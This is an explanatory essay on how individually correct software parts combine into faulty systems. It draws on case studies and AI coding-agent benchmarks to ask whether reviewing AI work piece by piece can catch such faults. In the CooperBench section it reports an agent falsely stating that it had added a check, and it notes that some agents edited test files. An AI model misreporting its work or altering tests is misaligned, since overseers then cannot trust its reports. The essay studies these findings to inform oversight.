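# How individually correct parts combine into faulty systems, and whether part-by-part review of AI work can find the faults

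## What it means for correct parts to make a faulty whole

A joint failure is a failure of a whole system in which every part does what its own specification requires. The parts can be functions in a program, devices in a machine, security protocols, or pieces of work from separate AI agents. Software developers, security researchers and accident investigators have all dealt with such failures. They now also matter to people who oversee AI systems, because these systems produce more code and research than anyone can read as a whole, and the obvious remedy is to check the output one piece at a time. Whether that can work depends on how joint failures arise, which a very short program can show.

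Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database. Two workers (AI coding agents, in the setting they study) start from the same copy of the code. Worker A speeds up lookups with a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves a trip to the database. Worker B, who cannot see A's changes, adds a function that changes many prices at once. Each worker delivers a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the two patches merge without a textual conflict. Slightly rewritten, the merged program is this:

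```
cache = {}                       # patch A

def get_price(item):             # patch A
    if item in cache:
        return cache[item]
    cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):   # patch A
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)

def bulk_update(prices):         # patch B
    db.update(prices)
```

`get_price` returns the cached price if the item is in the cache. Otherwise, it fetches the price from the database, caches a copy and returns it. A cached copy goes stale when the database changes, so Worker A's `update_price` writes the new price to the database and then deletes the cached copy with `cache.pop`, which makes the next lookup go back to the database. `bulk_update` writes the new prices to the database but doesn't delete the cached copies. It didn't need to when B wrote it, because B's copy of the code had no cache.

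Now suppose item x costs 100 and someone cuts the price to 80 with the bulk function.

| Call | Price in database | Price in cache | Returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `get_price("x")` | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| `bulk_update({"x": 80})` | 80 | 100 | nothing |
| `get_price("x")` | 80 | 100 | 100 (should be 80) |

The service will go on returning 100 until someone changes x through `update_price` or restarts the program.

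B's new way of writing prices violates an invariant, a condition that must stay true for as long as the system runs. Here the invariant is that every change to a price must also clear the cached copy of that price. A's patch introduced the invariant and satisfied it, but neither worker wrote it down.

Testing either patch by itself would not have revealed the fault. A can look up x, change it with `update_price`, look it up again and get 80. B can run the sequence in the table on B's own patch and also get 80, since without a cache every lookup goes to the database. A cannot run that sequence, because A's copy has no bulk function. The fault appears only after somebody merges the patches, because it needs both the cache and the bulk function.

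### Correct relative to what

A component, or part, is any unit, whatever its size, that people specify, build or review separately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, down to the level where people can't see any further structure or aren't interested in it. The price service is the whole in the example above, but it would be one small part of an online shop.

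Parts meet at interfaces, the boundaries across which they exchange data, calls or signals. A function's interface includes more than its name and arguments. `get_price` and `bulk_update` never call each other, and someone who compared their names and arguments would find nothing wrong, but they interact through the database they both use. *COUPLING and COHESION*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, classes modules that share variables as tightly coupled. The price service illustrates why, since nobody can tell whether `bulk_update` is safe without knowing what `get_price` keeps in memory.

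Program correctness, too, is always relative to something else, normally a specification, according to *Contracts and Assertions*, lecture notes from Aalborg University. *Correctness and Relative Correctness* (2015) applies the same idea to faults by saying that a feature of a program is a fault only because some alternative to it would make the program more correct with respect to a given specification. So if the shop's owner had agreed that displayed prices may lag by a day, 100 would be an acceptable answer and the merged program would have no fault.

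A joint failure between two parts therefore involves at least three specifications. A's patch meets the first (look prices up faster, and return the new price after a call to `update_price`). B's patch meets the second (write all these prices to the database). The merged program does not meet the third (a lookup returns the current price).

Developers have separate names for the tests at these levels. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, describes unit testing as verifying that separately testable pieces of software work in isolation, and integration testing as verifying the interactions among components. The sequence in the table, run on the merged code, is an integration test. SWEBOK also distinguishes a fault, the cause of a malfunction, from a failure, the undesired effect. It says no theoretical criterion can always identify the fault behind a failure, because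 several different changes might remove the failure. Here, a developer could make `bulk_update` clear the cache, make cached prices expire quickly, or remove the cache, and each repair would imply a different fault.

### Twenty good parts and one bad one

A whole can also fail simply because one of its parts is wrong. Suppose a program has twenty functions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of such programs contain at least one wrong function. This is accumulated error rather than joint failure, because the fault lies in a part that misses its specification, not in how the parts interact. Each function would need to be right about 99.7% of the time for all twenty to be right 95% of the time.

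Accumulated error and joint failure can both make a system score poorly even though its parts score well. The product of the parts' separate success rates is the baseline for telling them apart. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applied this baseline to language models. It joined pairs of school mathematics questions so that the answer to one became a number in the other, took the product of the model's accuracy on each set of questions as the expected score, and counted only the difference from that product as a reasoning gap. A model that scores 90% on one set and 80% on the other should score 72% on the pairs, so only a lower score, such as 60%, would suggest trouble combining the answers.

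In the twenty-part case, likewise, only a success rate below 36% is evidence of joint failure. Suppose 25% of the programs work, and a program with a wrong function never does. Then roughly three in ten of the programs whose functions are all correct still fail (1 − 0.25/0.36 ≈ 0.3).

The 36% baseline assumes that mistakes are independent. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this condition explicit for tasks with two subproblems. Accuracy on each subproblem must be the same alone as in the combined task, and success on one must be independent of success on the other. Without independence, the share of fully correct programs can reach 95% if mistakes cluster, as when one misread requirement spoils many functions in the same program. It can fall to zero if mistakes are spread as thinly as possible, one to a program. A rate below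 36% is therefore evidence of joint failure but not proof, and a rate above 36% does not rule it out, since clustered mistakes can mask it.

A cleaner method is to look only at cases in which every part is correct and check whether the whole works. STALE, Xia and colleagues' benchmark for parallel coding agents, does this by counting a test as evidence of interference only if it passes with each patch alone and fails with the patches combined.

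Checking each part reduces accumulated error but doesn't eliminate it, because checkers make mistakes. Liu and colleagues analyse a chain of N steps in which a check accepts or rejects each step and the model retries after a rejection. More retries make it more likely that some attempt passes, but not that the attempt that passes is correct. To guarantee that the chain succeeds with probability 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted steps must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which for twenty steps and a 95% target is about 0.26%, or one wrong acceptance in 390. The theorem also assumes that if every retained step is correct, the final answer is correct. In a joint failure that assumption is false, and no improvement in the checker can make up for it.

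Mathematics offers a loose analogy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, broke 354 problems into intermediate steps and tested six language models on both the steps and the full problems. After likely grading errors were removed, each model still failed 24–37% of the full problems despite solving every tested step separately, even when the prompt listed the steps and their answers. Those percentages do not apply to mathematics in general, because the team selected problems on which a small model had already shown a gap between the steps and the whole. Some of the gap may also be ordinary error. A model needed only one success in eight attempts to be counted as solving a step, and the last step, in which it combines the results, was not tested separately.

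One problem they audited is harder to explain away. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved both steps in all eight attempts. It was then given both answers and failed the full problem in all eight attempts. Another model solved it from the same material in six of eight. But Qwen3-8B answered the steps in separate prompts, so nobody joined finished parts together as the developers of the price service did.

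### The unwritten specification

A sceptic can object that joint failures do not exist. If the merged program returns the wrong price, the sceptic would say, then some part broke a rule it should have followed, and the specification merely left that rule out. If B's instructions had included the line "clear the cached price after every write", B's patch would have been wrong in the ordinary way and a unit test could have caught it. Avižienis and colleagues call the missing line a specification fault of the omission type, and they count a service as failing even when it meets its specification, if that specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

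The objection is right that somebody can describe any joint failure as a fault of one part, but that description comes after the failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise such an event as a failure only once it has happened, for instance through its consequences, and that identifying it may take judgment. Somebody also has to choose which part to fault. B could have had a duty to clear the cache, or A could have had a duty never to trust a stored price that other code might change.

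The person reviewing B's patch has B's instructions, the one-line function, and a codebase with no cache in it. A rule about clearing the cache would have had nothing to refer to. The reviewer can compare the patch only with the existing specification, and by that standard the patch is correct. Calling the fault an omission is accurate, but it doesn't help the reviewer find it.

The sceptic is right that writing the rule down helps a great deal when somebody knows what to write. In a worked example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two coding agents each wrote part of one class (a bundle of data and functions), and one stored the students as a list while the other used a dict, a lookup table. A model that merged the halves using the documented specification, which called for a dict, produced code that passed 96.8% of the tests. When the merging model had a full report of the conflicts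 but only bare function signatures as a specification, its code passed 2 of 31 tests. Even with the conflicts listed, the model still needed to know which version was intended. This is only one example, and its specification already contained the answer.

Written rules also go out of date. David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on dividing programs into modules, gives an example in his slides *Modularization by Information Hiding*. Compiler and database experts agreed on a shared data format over lunch and wrote it on a napkin, which people copied and filed. The format later changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the components did not work together. According to Parnas, spreading such information through a program creates "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules".

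### Accepting the whole when every part passes

Part-by-part review accepts the whole if every part, examined separately, has passed. It can fail in two ways. A reviewer may pass a part that is wrong, and then more time, better tools or a second reader will help. Or every verdict may be right and the whole still faulty. In the price service, a reviewer with unlimited patience would still approve the cache and the bulk update, and so approve a service that returns the wrong price. Part-by-part review is safe only where the specifications of the parts together guarantee the specification of the whole, which they did not in the price service.

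People who oversee AI systems still have a strong reason to want the rule, because AI produces so much work to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also measured human review of pull requests, the proposed sets of changes that developers review before merging, in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on pull requests with no detected AI use, and to 36% on those with detected AI use.

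Comments are only a proxy for attention. The share of pull requests without detected AI use that got a human review held at about 80%, though reviewers wrote less about each line. A person can read one pull request in a morning, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a single research contribution may consist of hundreds of commits and many pull requests, and that very few people could hold all of that in their heads at once. They expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output goes beyond what experts can understand.

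Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems reliably when their abilities may exceed the supervisor's. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes in this field proposals such as recursive reward modeling, which divide a hard evaluation into smaller ones that people can supervise and recombine. A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to point out faults in another model's output. *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions this approach for code, among other domains. A critic model that receives only B's patch is no better placed than B's human reviewer, because the cache is in the other patch.

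## Parts that make different assumptions about each other

In the price service, Worker B broke a rule about a cache that B had never seen. Joint failures also happen between parts whose developers built them to work together, when one part supplies something slightly different from what the other expects. Spark, a widely used engine for analysing large amounts of data, often reads its files from a storage system called HDFS. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, describe how a Spark job can fail on a perfectly good file:

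1. The job opens a file in HDFS and looks up its size.
2. The file is compressed, and HDFS gives the size of compressed files as −1.
3. Spark checks that the size is at least 0, since no file can have a negative length.
4. The check fails and the job stops.

HDFS guarantees that a size is either −1 or at least 0, but Spark assumes it is at least 0. In general, if part A's output always lies in a set G, and part B works correctly on any input in a set H, the two are safe together only if everything in G is also in H. Here G contains −1, which is not in H.

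One reviewer checks that HDFS's output stays within G, and another checks that Spark handles everything in H. Both checks succeed, as do tests on uncompressed files, but neither reviewer's job includes comparing G with H. The obvious remedy is to write each part's assumptions and guarantees as a contract that a machine can check, but few developers do this for the boundaries between separate systems. Without such a contract, a mismatch can stay harmless for years, until a value that is in G but not in H turns up.

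### A guidance unit from an earlier rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby. The units measured the rocket's movements and sent the results to an on-board computer, which steered the engine nozzles. Their software was practically the same as that on Ariane 4, the previous model.

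That software included a routine for aligning the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for a while after lift-off, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the launch team to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this, but its developers kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

The routine used a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number exceeded the limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data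 to the on-board computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

A reviewer who looked only at the guidance unit could have seen the risky conversion, as its developers did. They found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin made the other three safe. A reviewer would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to discover that this reasoning failed for the horizontal bias, and the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The unit's shutdown also followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception (an error that interrupts a program). The Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

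The shutdown rule depended on a second assumption, that exceptions come from random hardware faults. A random fault would stop one unit and leave the other working. But both units ran the same software on nearly the same measurements, so the same error stopped both. A reviewer of the on-board computer could have asked what it would receive from a unit that had stopped, but would have had no reason to expect both to stop at once.

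The Board blamed specification and design errors, which supports the sceptic's argument in the previous section. It also blamed the reviews and tests of the whole system. The project team simulated many complete flights, but used software models in place of the real guidance units, partly because they considered the units fully qualified on their own. After the accident, investigators ran the real software on the flight's trajectory data, and it failed in the same way.

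### Reuse and hidden assumptions

A part built for one setting keeps that setting's assumptions when it is reused in another. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes this problem in the building of Aesop, a system that generates software design tools, from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between programs, and a generator for calls from one program to another. Many projects had used each package, and all four came with source code. The team expected to combine them in six months with one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting system was slow and very large.

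The team traced almost all their difficulties to conflicting assumptions among the packages, and named the problem architectural mismatch. One of the most serious conflicts was over which part controlled the program. Graphical and event-driven programs typically contain an event loop, which waits for something to happen, such as a mouse click or a message, and then calls the right code. The broadcast mechanism and the graphics toolkit each handled events in its own way, and the team had to change the broadcast mechanism's loop substantially before the two would work together.

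This is one team's account of its own project. The team considered whether it was simply bad at building systems, but suspected that others who had tried similar work would recognise the problems. In a follow-up subtitled *Why Reuse is Still So Hard*, the same three researchers reported that architectural mismatch remained an important concern. Their packages at least failed during development, so the team lost only time. Ariane's guidance units had already flown successfully on another rocket, which made them easier to trust.

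### Two units of force

Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost as it arrived at Mars in September 1999, is a less clear case than its reputation suggests. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that only one of the two teams involved was following the agreed convention on units. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a statement from JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, reported that one team had used English units and the other metric, which sounds as if each team was following its own convention.

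The Mars Climate Orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum from its flywheels. After each firing, a program on the ground calculated the thrust and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software used to work out the spacecraft's path. A written interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software counted less than a quarter of the real push. The navigators planned a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Later estimates put it at 57 km, and the team thought the orbiter could not survive below 80 km.

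The ground program broke its own specification, so this was not a joint failure. A reviewer of that program could have found the error by comparing its output units with the interface document, but a review of the navigation software would not have revealed it, because that software correctly expected metric units. According to NASA, the developers did not use the specification properly when they built and tested the program, and nobody seems to have tested the chain from end to end. Tang and colleagues call the orbiter a classic failure of interaction between systems, but it doesn't fit their definition, which requires each side to meet its own specification.

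A second cause does look like a joint failure. The engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day so that the momentum from sunlight on its lopsided solar panel would cancel out. They dropped the flip after a later study found it unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators how this would affect the flight path. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and every firing added to the error from the wrong units.

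Comparing the parts would have helped. The orbiter's on-board software calculated the same thruster data in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the problem.

### Counting interface faults

Older studies of software faults often have a category for interfaces. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, cite Perry and Evangelist, who attributed 68% of the faults in one large system to interfaces, and Basili and Perricone, who found that interface faults were the largest class of fault in a medium-sized system, at 39%. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) summarises a 1991 study of four products in which misunderstood interfaces accounted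 for two major patterns of error.

These figures show that faults are common at interfaces. They don't measure how common joint failures are, because interface faults also include cases where one program breaks a written interface rule, as the orbiter's ground program did. Researchers have also defined interface faults more or less broadly, so the gap between 39% and 68% may be due as much to differences in definition as to differences in the software.

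For their own study, Perry and Stieg surveyed developers of a system of over a million lines at AT&T, where three to fifteen colleagues reviewed each design, three to five reviewed the code, and developers tested units separately. Many faults still got past the reviews, and tests of the entire system found more requirements, design and coding faults than any other phase of testing. But people also looked hardest during those tests, and the project kept no record of the faults that reviewers had caught earlier, so we can't tell from the study how well the reviews worked.

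Nearly 16% of all the reports turned out to involve no fault. In these cases somebody had misunderstood an interface or what the system was supposed to do, which Perry and Stieg blamed largely on informal and out-of-date documentation.

### Failures between cloud systems

Tang and colleagues define a cross-system interaction failure as one caused by a discrepancy between two independent systems, neither of which is faulty by its own specification. They exclude cases in which one system goes down and the other fails to handle the outage.

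They first read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services and judged that 11 of them (20%) were such failures. These 11 outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them disrupted other services too. In one, a monitor that Google had taken out of service reported that the company's user-identity system was using zero resources. The quota system, which decides how much capacity each service gets, treated the zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's capacity, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail. The 20% is a rough figure, since cloud companies usually publish only their worst incidents and the reports contained few technical details.

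They then studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Spark and HDFS. They drew 360 records at random from those of resolved, serious problems that mentioned at least two of these systems, and found 120 interaction failures. They sorted the failures by plane, meaning the kind of work the systems were doing together.

| Plane | What it covers | Failures | Most common source |
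| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Reading and writing tables, files and streams | 61 (51%) | Metadata (50 of 61) |
| Management | Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | Configuration (30 of 39) |
| Control | Scheduling, allocating resources, recovery | 20 (17%) | Misuse of another system's interface (13 of 20) |

Metadata is information about data, such as a file's name or a table's column types, and problems with it caused 82% of the data-plane failures. The −1 for compressed files is an example. Tables, the most complicated form of data in the study, accounted for 35 of the 61 cases, and simple pairs of keys and values for none. In the management plane, 18 of the 30 configuration failures happened because one system silently ignored or overwrote a setting meant for the other.

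The control-plane failures can be harder to foresee, because the mismatch may be in timing. Flink, which processes streams of data, gets its computing power from YARN in units called containers. Every 500 milliseconds Flink requests the containers it still needs, and it lowers its count only when YARN reports that it has allocated some. If YARN takes longer than 500 milliseconds, Flink's next request includes the containers it is already waiting for as well as new ones. Xu and Sun point out in a later talk, *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, that YARN treats these repeats as new requests, so requests for one, two and then three containers add up to six. In the case Tang and colleagues describe, the total passed 4,000 and overloaded YARN.

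Repeating an unanswered request and treating each request as new are both sensible policies. In May 2019, Flink's developers first made the 500-millisecond interval adjustable. In November they changed Flink to clear requests faster, and finally they rewrote it so that it no longer assumed a prompt answer.

Developers often skip the rewrite. In 46 of the 115 cases with a code fix, they only added a check or better error handling. Spark's developers fixed the HDFS problem by changing "at least 0" to "at least −1", so any other program that reads from HDFS could still fail the same way.

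The 120 cases probably include some ordinary faults. One of Tang and colleagues' examples is a bug in Hive, a system for querying stored tables, that made it ignore changes to Spark's settings. The sample also leans towards visible failures. Of the 120 cases, 89 involved a crash or something similar, and people are less likely to notice and report a wrong answer.

Of the 115 fixes, 68 were in connectors, the modules that each handle communication with one outside system. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code in Flink and similar systems. A reviewer looking for this kind of fault therefore has a small area to search, but needs to know how the outside system behaves. Existing tests rarely show this. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests ran Spark with another system, and each of those used one fixed version.

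### Testing Spark and Hive together

To see whether testing could find such discrepancies before they caused failures, Tang and colleagues wrote data through one interface of Spark or Hive and read it back through another. They used 422 test values, roughly half valid and half invalid, and three storage formats. Valid data had to come back unchanged, and the systems had to reject or visibly correct invalid data. Results also had to be the same across interfaces and formats.

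This simple test exposed 15 discrepancies. In one, a small whole number written through Spark could not be read back, because the storage format had converted it to a larger number type and had no step for converting it back. In another, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error in one Spark interface and became an empty value in another.

The researchers reported 13 of the 15 to the developers, who had acknowledged nine and confirmed two as bugs by the time of publication. For others, the developers replied that users could avoid the problem by changing the settings. One would expect that reply if neither system was wrong by its own rules, but it leaves users to find the right combination among more than 350 settings in one of Spark's interfaces alone. The test found discrepancies rather than failures, so it shows that data can come back altered but not how often this has hurt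 anyone.

### Old and new versions of one system

The two parts can also be two versions of the same program. Suppose version 1 puts the day first in dates and version 2 puts the month first. Each version handles its own files correctly, but version 2 reads 3 April in a version 1 file as 4 March. The same can happen during an upgrade, if machines running the old version exchange messages with machines running the new one. A team can test both versions thoroughly and still miss this fault unless it tests them on each other's data.

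Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of Azure in which inconsistent data formats between components or versions caused 21% of incidents. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) examined 123 upgrade failures that users had reported in eight widely used systems. It also introduced a testing tool, which found 20 further upgrade failures in four systems, and checkers that inspect code without running it. The checkers found more than 800 incompatibilities between the data formats of different versions. Not all of these will cause a failure, but the developers of HBase, a database in the Hadoop family, asked to add the checkers to their tools.

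## Code changes that pass alone and fail when merged

Spark and HDFS are separate systems, so anyone who connects them can see a boundary to check. Two changes to the same system also have to work together, but the boundary between them is harder to see. Researchers first identified this problem in telephone systems and named it feature interaction.

*Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) gives an example with two optional phone features. Call forwarding on busy sends a call to another number if the subscriber is already on the phone. Call waiting keeps the new call on the subscriber's own line until the subscriber can answer. If a subscriber has both features and a call arrives during another call, the features conflict because the new call can't both go to another number and wait on the subscriber's line.

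Each feature may meet its own specification. But if neither specification mentions the other feature, nothing determines what the system should do, and the result may depend on which piece of software handles the call first. A single rule, such as "call waiting takes priority", would settle this case, but the number of cases grows much faster than the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and somebody has to think of a combination before they can write a rule for it.

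*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) sorts the research on telephone services into three trends: software engineering approaches, formal methods (mathematical analysis of specifications), and online techniques, which deal with conflicts while the system is running. Researchers know less about how often feature interactions occur. According to the position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, they also don't know enough about the kinds of interaction in real systems.

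### What a merge compares

Developers now face the same problem whenever they work in parallel on one codebase. Version control software, such as Git, lets each of them change a separate copy, then merges the changes by comparing both copies with the version they started from. If only one developer changed a group of lines, the merged program gets that developer's version. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a textual conflict, which somebody has to resolve. Git compares lines of text without analyzing what the program means.

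Xia and colleagues give an example using Django, a Python web framework. Its function `phone2numeric` turns the letters in a phone number into digits. One patch renames it `phone_to_numeric`. Another adds a function that strips spaces and hyphens from a phone number and then calls `phone2numeric`. Each patch works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict because they change different lines. But in the merged code, the new function calls a name that no longer exists, and the program stops with an error.

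At least an error message is easy to notice. The stale price in the price-cache example produced none.

### How often concurrent changes clash

Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, measured such clashes at Uber, the ride-hailing company, which keeps much of its code in a few giant repositories. Developers there submit a change for merging into the mainline, the main shared version of the code, after reviewers have approved it. A change breaks the mainline if any build step then fails, for example compiling the code or running the unit tests. The team said that n changes have a real conflict if:

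- the first n − 1 changes together do not break the mainline,
- the nth change alone does not break it, and
- all n changes together do break it.

This is close to the definition of a joint failure, with the build steps standing in for the specification.

The chance of a real conflict was 5% for two pending changes that touched the same logical part of the repository, and 40% for 16 such changes. Some growth is inevitable, since the newest change can conflict with any of the 15 before it. If each of those 15 had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with it, the total would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, so the measured risk grew a little more slowly.

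The 5% probably overstates how often changes merge cleanly and then fail, because the team's examples of conflicts include textual ones. But it leaves out conflicts that the build steps don't expose. Still, reviewers had approved each of these changes separately, and that did not prevent the conflicts.

Before one release of Uber's app for riders, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, after each had passed its tests. Together the changes made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours searching for the few changes responsible, while new changes kept arriving and made the problem worse.

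### Merge queues

A merge queue prevents these breakages by testing each change on the code it will be merged into. In its simplest form, the queue takes one change at a time, applies it to the latest mainline, runs every build step, and merges the change only if they all pass. If two changes clash, the first is already in the mainline when the queue tests the second, so the tests run on the combination.

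Building changes one at a time is too slow for a large company. With a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of build steps for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days. Uber's system, SubmitQueue, therefore starts some builds before earlier ones finish.

Suppose changes C1 and C2 are waiting to merge, in that order. While the build for C1 runs, SubmitQueue can already build C2 on top of C1. If C1 passes, this combined build determines whether C2 can merge. If C1 fails, the combined build is useless, and C2 needs a build without C1. So if C1 has a 90% chance of passing, the combined build has a 90% chance of being useful, and a build of C2 alone has a 10% chance.

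For n waiting changes there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible builds, but only n of them will turn out to be useful. With ten changes, that is ten useful builds out of 1,023. SubmitQueue uses a statistical model of past changes to choose the builds most likely to be useful. In the model, the chance that C2 passes on top of C1 is the chance that C2 passes alone minus the chance that the two conflict. If C2 has a 95% chance of passing alone and a 5% chance of conflicting with C1, it has a 90% chance of passing on top of C1.

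Unrelated changes can skip this process and merge in parallel. Build software divides code into targets, units that it can build separately. Two changes can be related even if they affect different targets. Suppose C1 edits target X, while C2 makes target Z depend on X. Separately, the changes affect different targets, but after both, Z relies on a version of X that C2's author never used, just as the new phone function relied on a name that another patch had removed. SubmitQueue therefore also traces dependencies through the combined code.

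In one week before Uber launched SubmitQueue, its iOS mainline passed all its build steps only 52% of the time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues reported that the mainlines had stayed healthy at all times since the launch, which was more than a year before their paper. SubmitQueue needs extra computing, however. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber ran an average of 3.4 to 5.4 builds per change in its three main repositories in mid-2024, and that better predictions cut this to between 1.9 and 2.6. GitHub and GitLab also offer merge queues, but according to Juloori and colleagues, these assume that every earlier change will succeed, so they must retest the later changes when one fails.

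A merge queue catches only the faults that its tests expose. It would catch the stale price only if one of Worker B's tests looked up the price both before and after the bulk change, and B had no particular reason to write such a test.

### STALE: counting only the failures that merging causes

Uber's figures mix textual conflicts with failures after a clean merge. Xia and colleagues' STALE benchmark isolates the second kind by counting only tests that pass with each patch alone and fail after the merge. If test 4 fails with patch A alone, and tests 2 and 4 fail after the merge, only test 2 counts. A pair of patches qualifies only if each patch also passes the tests for its own task. The merge uses the same two patches as the separate runs, so variation between an agent's attempts can't affect the result.

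The researchers' first procedure overstated how often patches interfered with each other. They tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. If B's patch alone broke one of A's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran both tasks' tests in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

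They applied the corrected measure to three kinds of task. The synthetic tasks add four small helper functions to Django. An agent writes code that calls the helpers, while a scripted patch changes some of them by renaming them, adding a required argument, or changing their return type. For renames and new arguments, every run had exactly as many failures as changed helpers, which isn't surprising because the agent had little choice about how to write its code.

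The second kind comes from 685 Django pull requests that developers had already merged. Among these, 4,262 pairs edited at least one file in common. The researchers kept the 417 pairs whose patches merged without textual conflict and whose tests worked from a shared starting point. Agents then solved the two tasks in each pair separately. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, and it involved a single test.

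For the third kind, the researchers chose 12 existing Django helper functions and made the same three scripted changes to each. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had to write a new function that used the helper, without seeing the change. Every pair merged cleanly, but 105 of 108 runs (97%) showed interference. When the model received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the others failed because the model, told about a new required argument, edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict.

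Xia and colleagues think the real pairs interfered so little because development and review had already made the patches compatible. They add that the 97% figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen in everyday work, because they built those tasks to clash.

Both points seem right, though review of single changes probably isn't the whole explanation. Uber's reviewers approved changes one by one, and conflicts still occurred among changes waiting to merge. A pull request in Django's history also had to work with whatever developers merged before it, and its author may have repaired it in the process. How the researchers selected pairs matters too. In a representative batch of candidates, they rejected about 36% for textual conflicts, and such pairs may be more likely than others to clash in meaning. To learn how often agents' patches interfere, researchers would need records of parallel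 work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Xia and colleagues name this as the next step.

### CooperBench: two agents that can talk

The messages in STALE were complete, accurate descriptions of finished work, but agents that work at the same time have to describe unfinished changes to a partner who cannot see them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each get a feature to add and their own copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two patches and run the tests for both features. They knew the features were compatible because they had first written a single solution containing all of them.

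Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded roughly twice as often.

This 25% doesn't measure how common joint failures are, because a pair can fail when one patch is faulty on its own. A pair also fails if its patches have a textual conflict, though a small model tries to repair trivial ones such as differences in indentation. Even the reference solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. To isolate joint failure, the researchers would have needed to run each patch alone and keep only the pairs in which both passed, as in STALE.

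Joint failures do seem to be among the causes, however. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit, and their edits didn't overlap. But they never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Letting agents send messages made textual conflicts much less common for most models, but it did not significantly improve any model's success rate.

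The messages were often vague, late or wrong. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not verify the claim because it had no access to the first agent's copy. In another case, an agent was told clearly what its partner would add, then wrote its own code as if the addition would not exist. The researchers read 50 failed attempts in detail and attributed 42% of them to this kind of mistake.

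In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature, some of the drop comes from individual mistakes adding up. If each agent were right about 83% of the time, independently of the others, two agents would both be right about 69% of the time and four would all be right about 47% of the time. The rest of the drop, from 47% to 30%, could come from changes that work alone but fail together, or from textual conflicts, which become more likely as more agents edit the same files.

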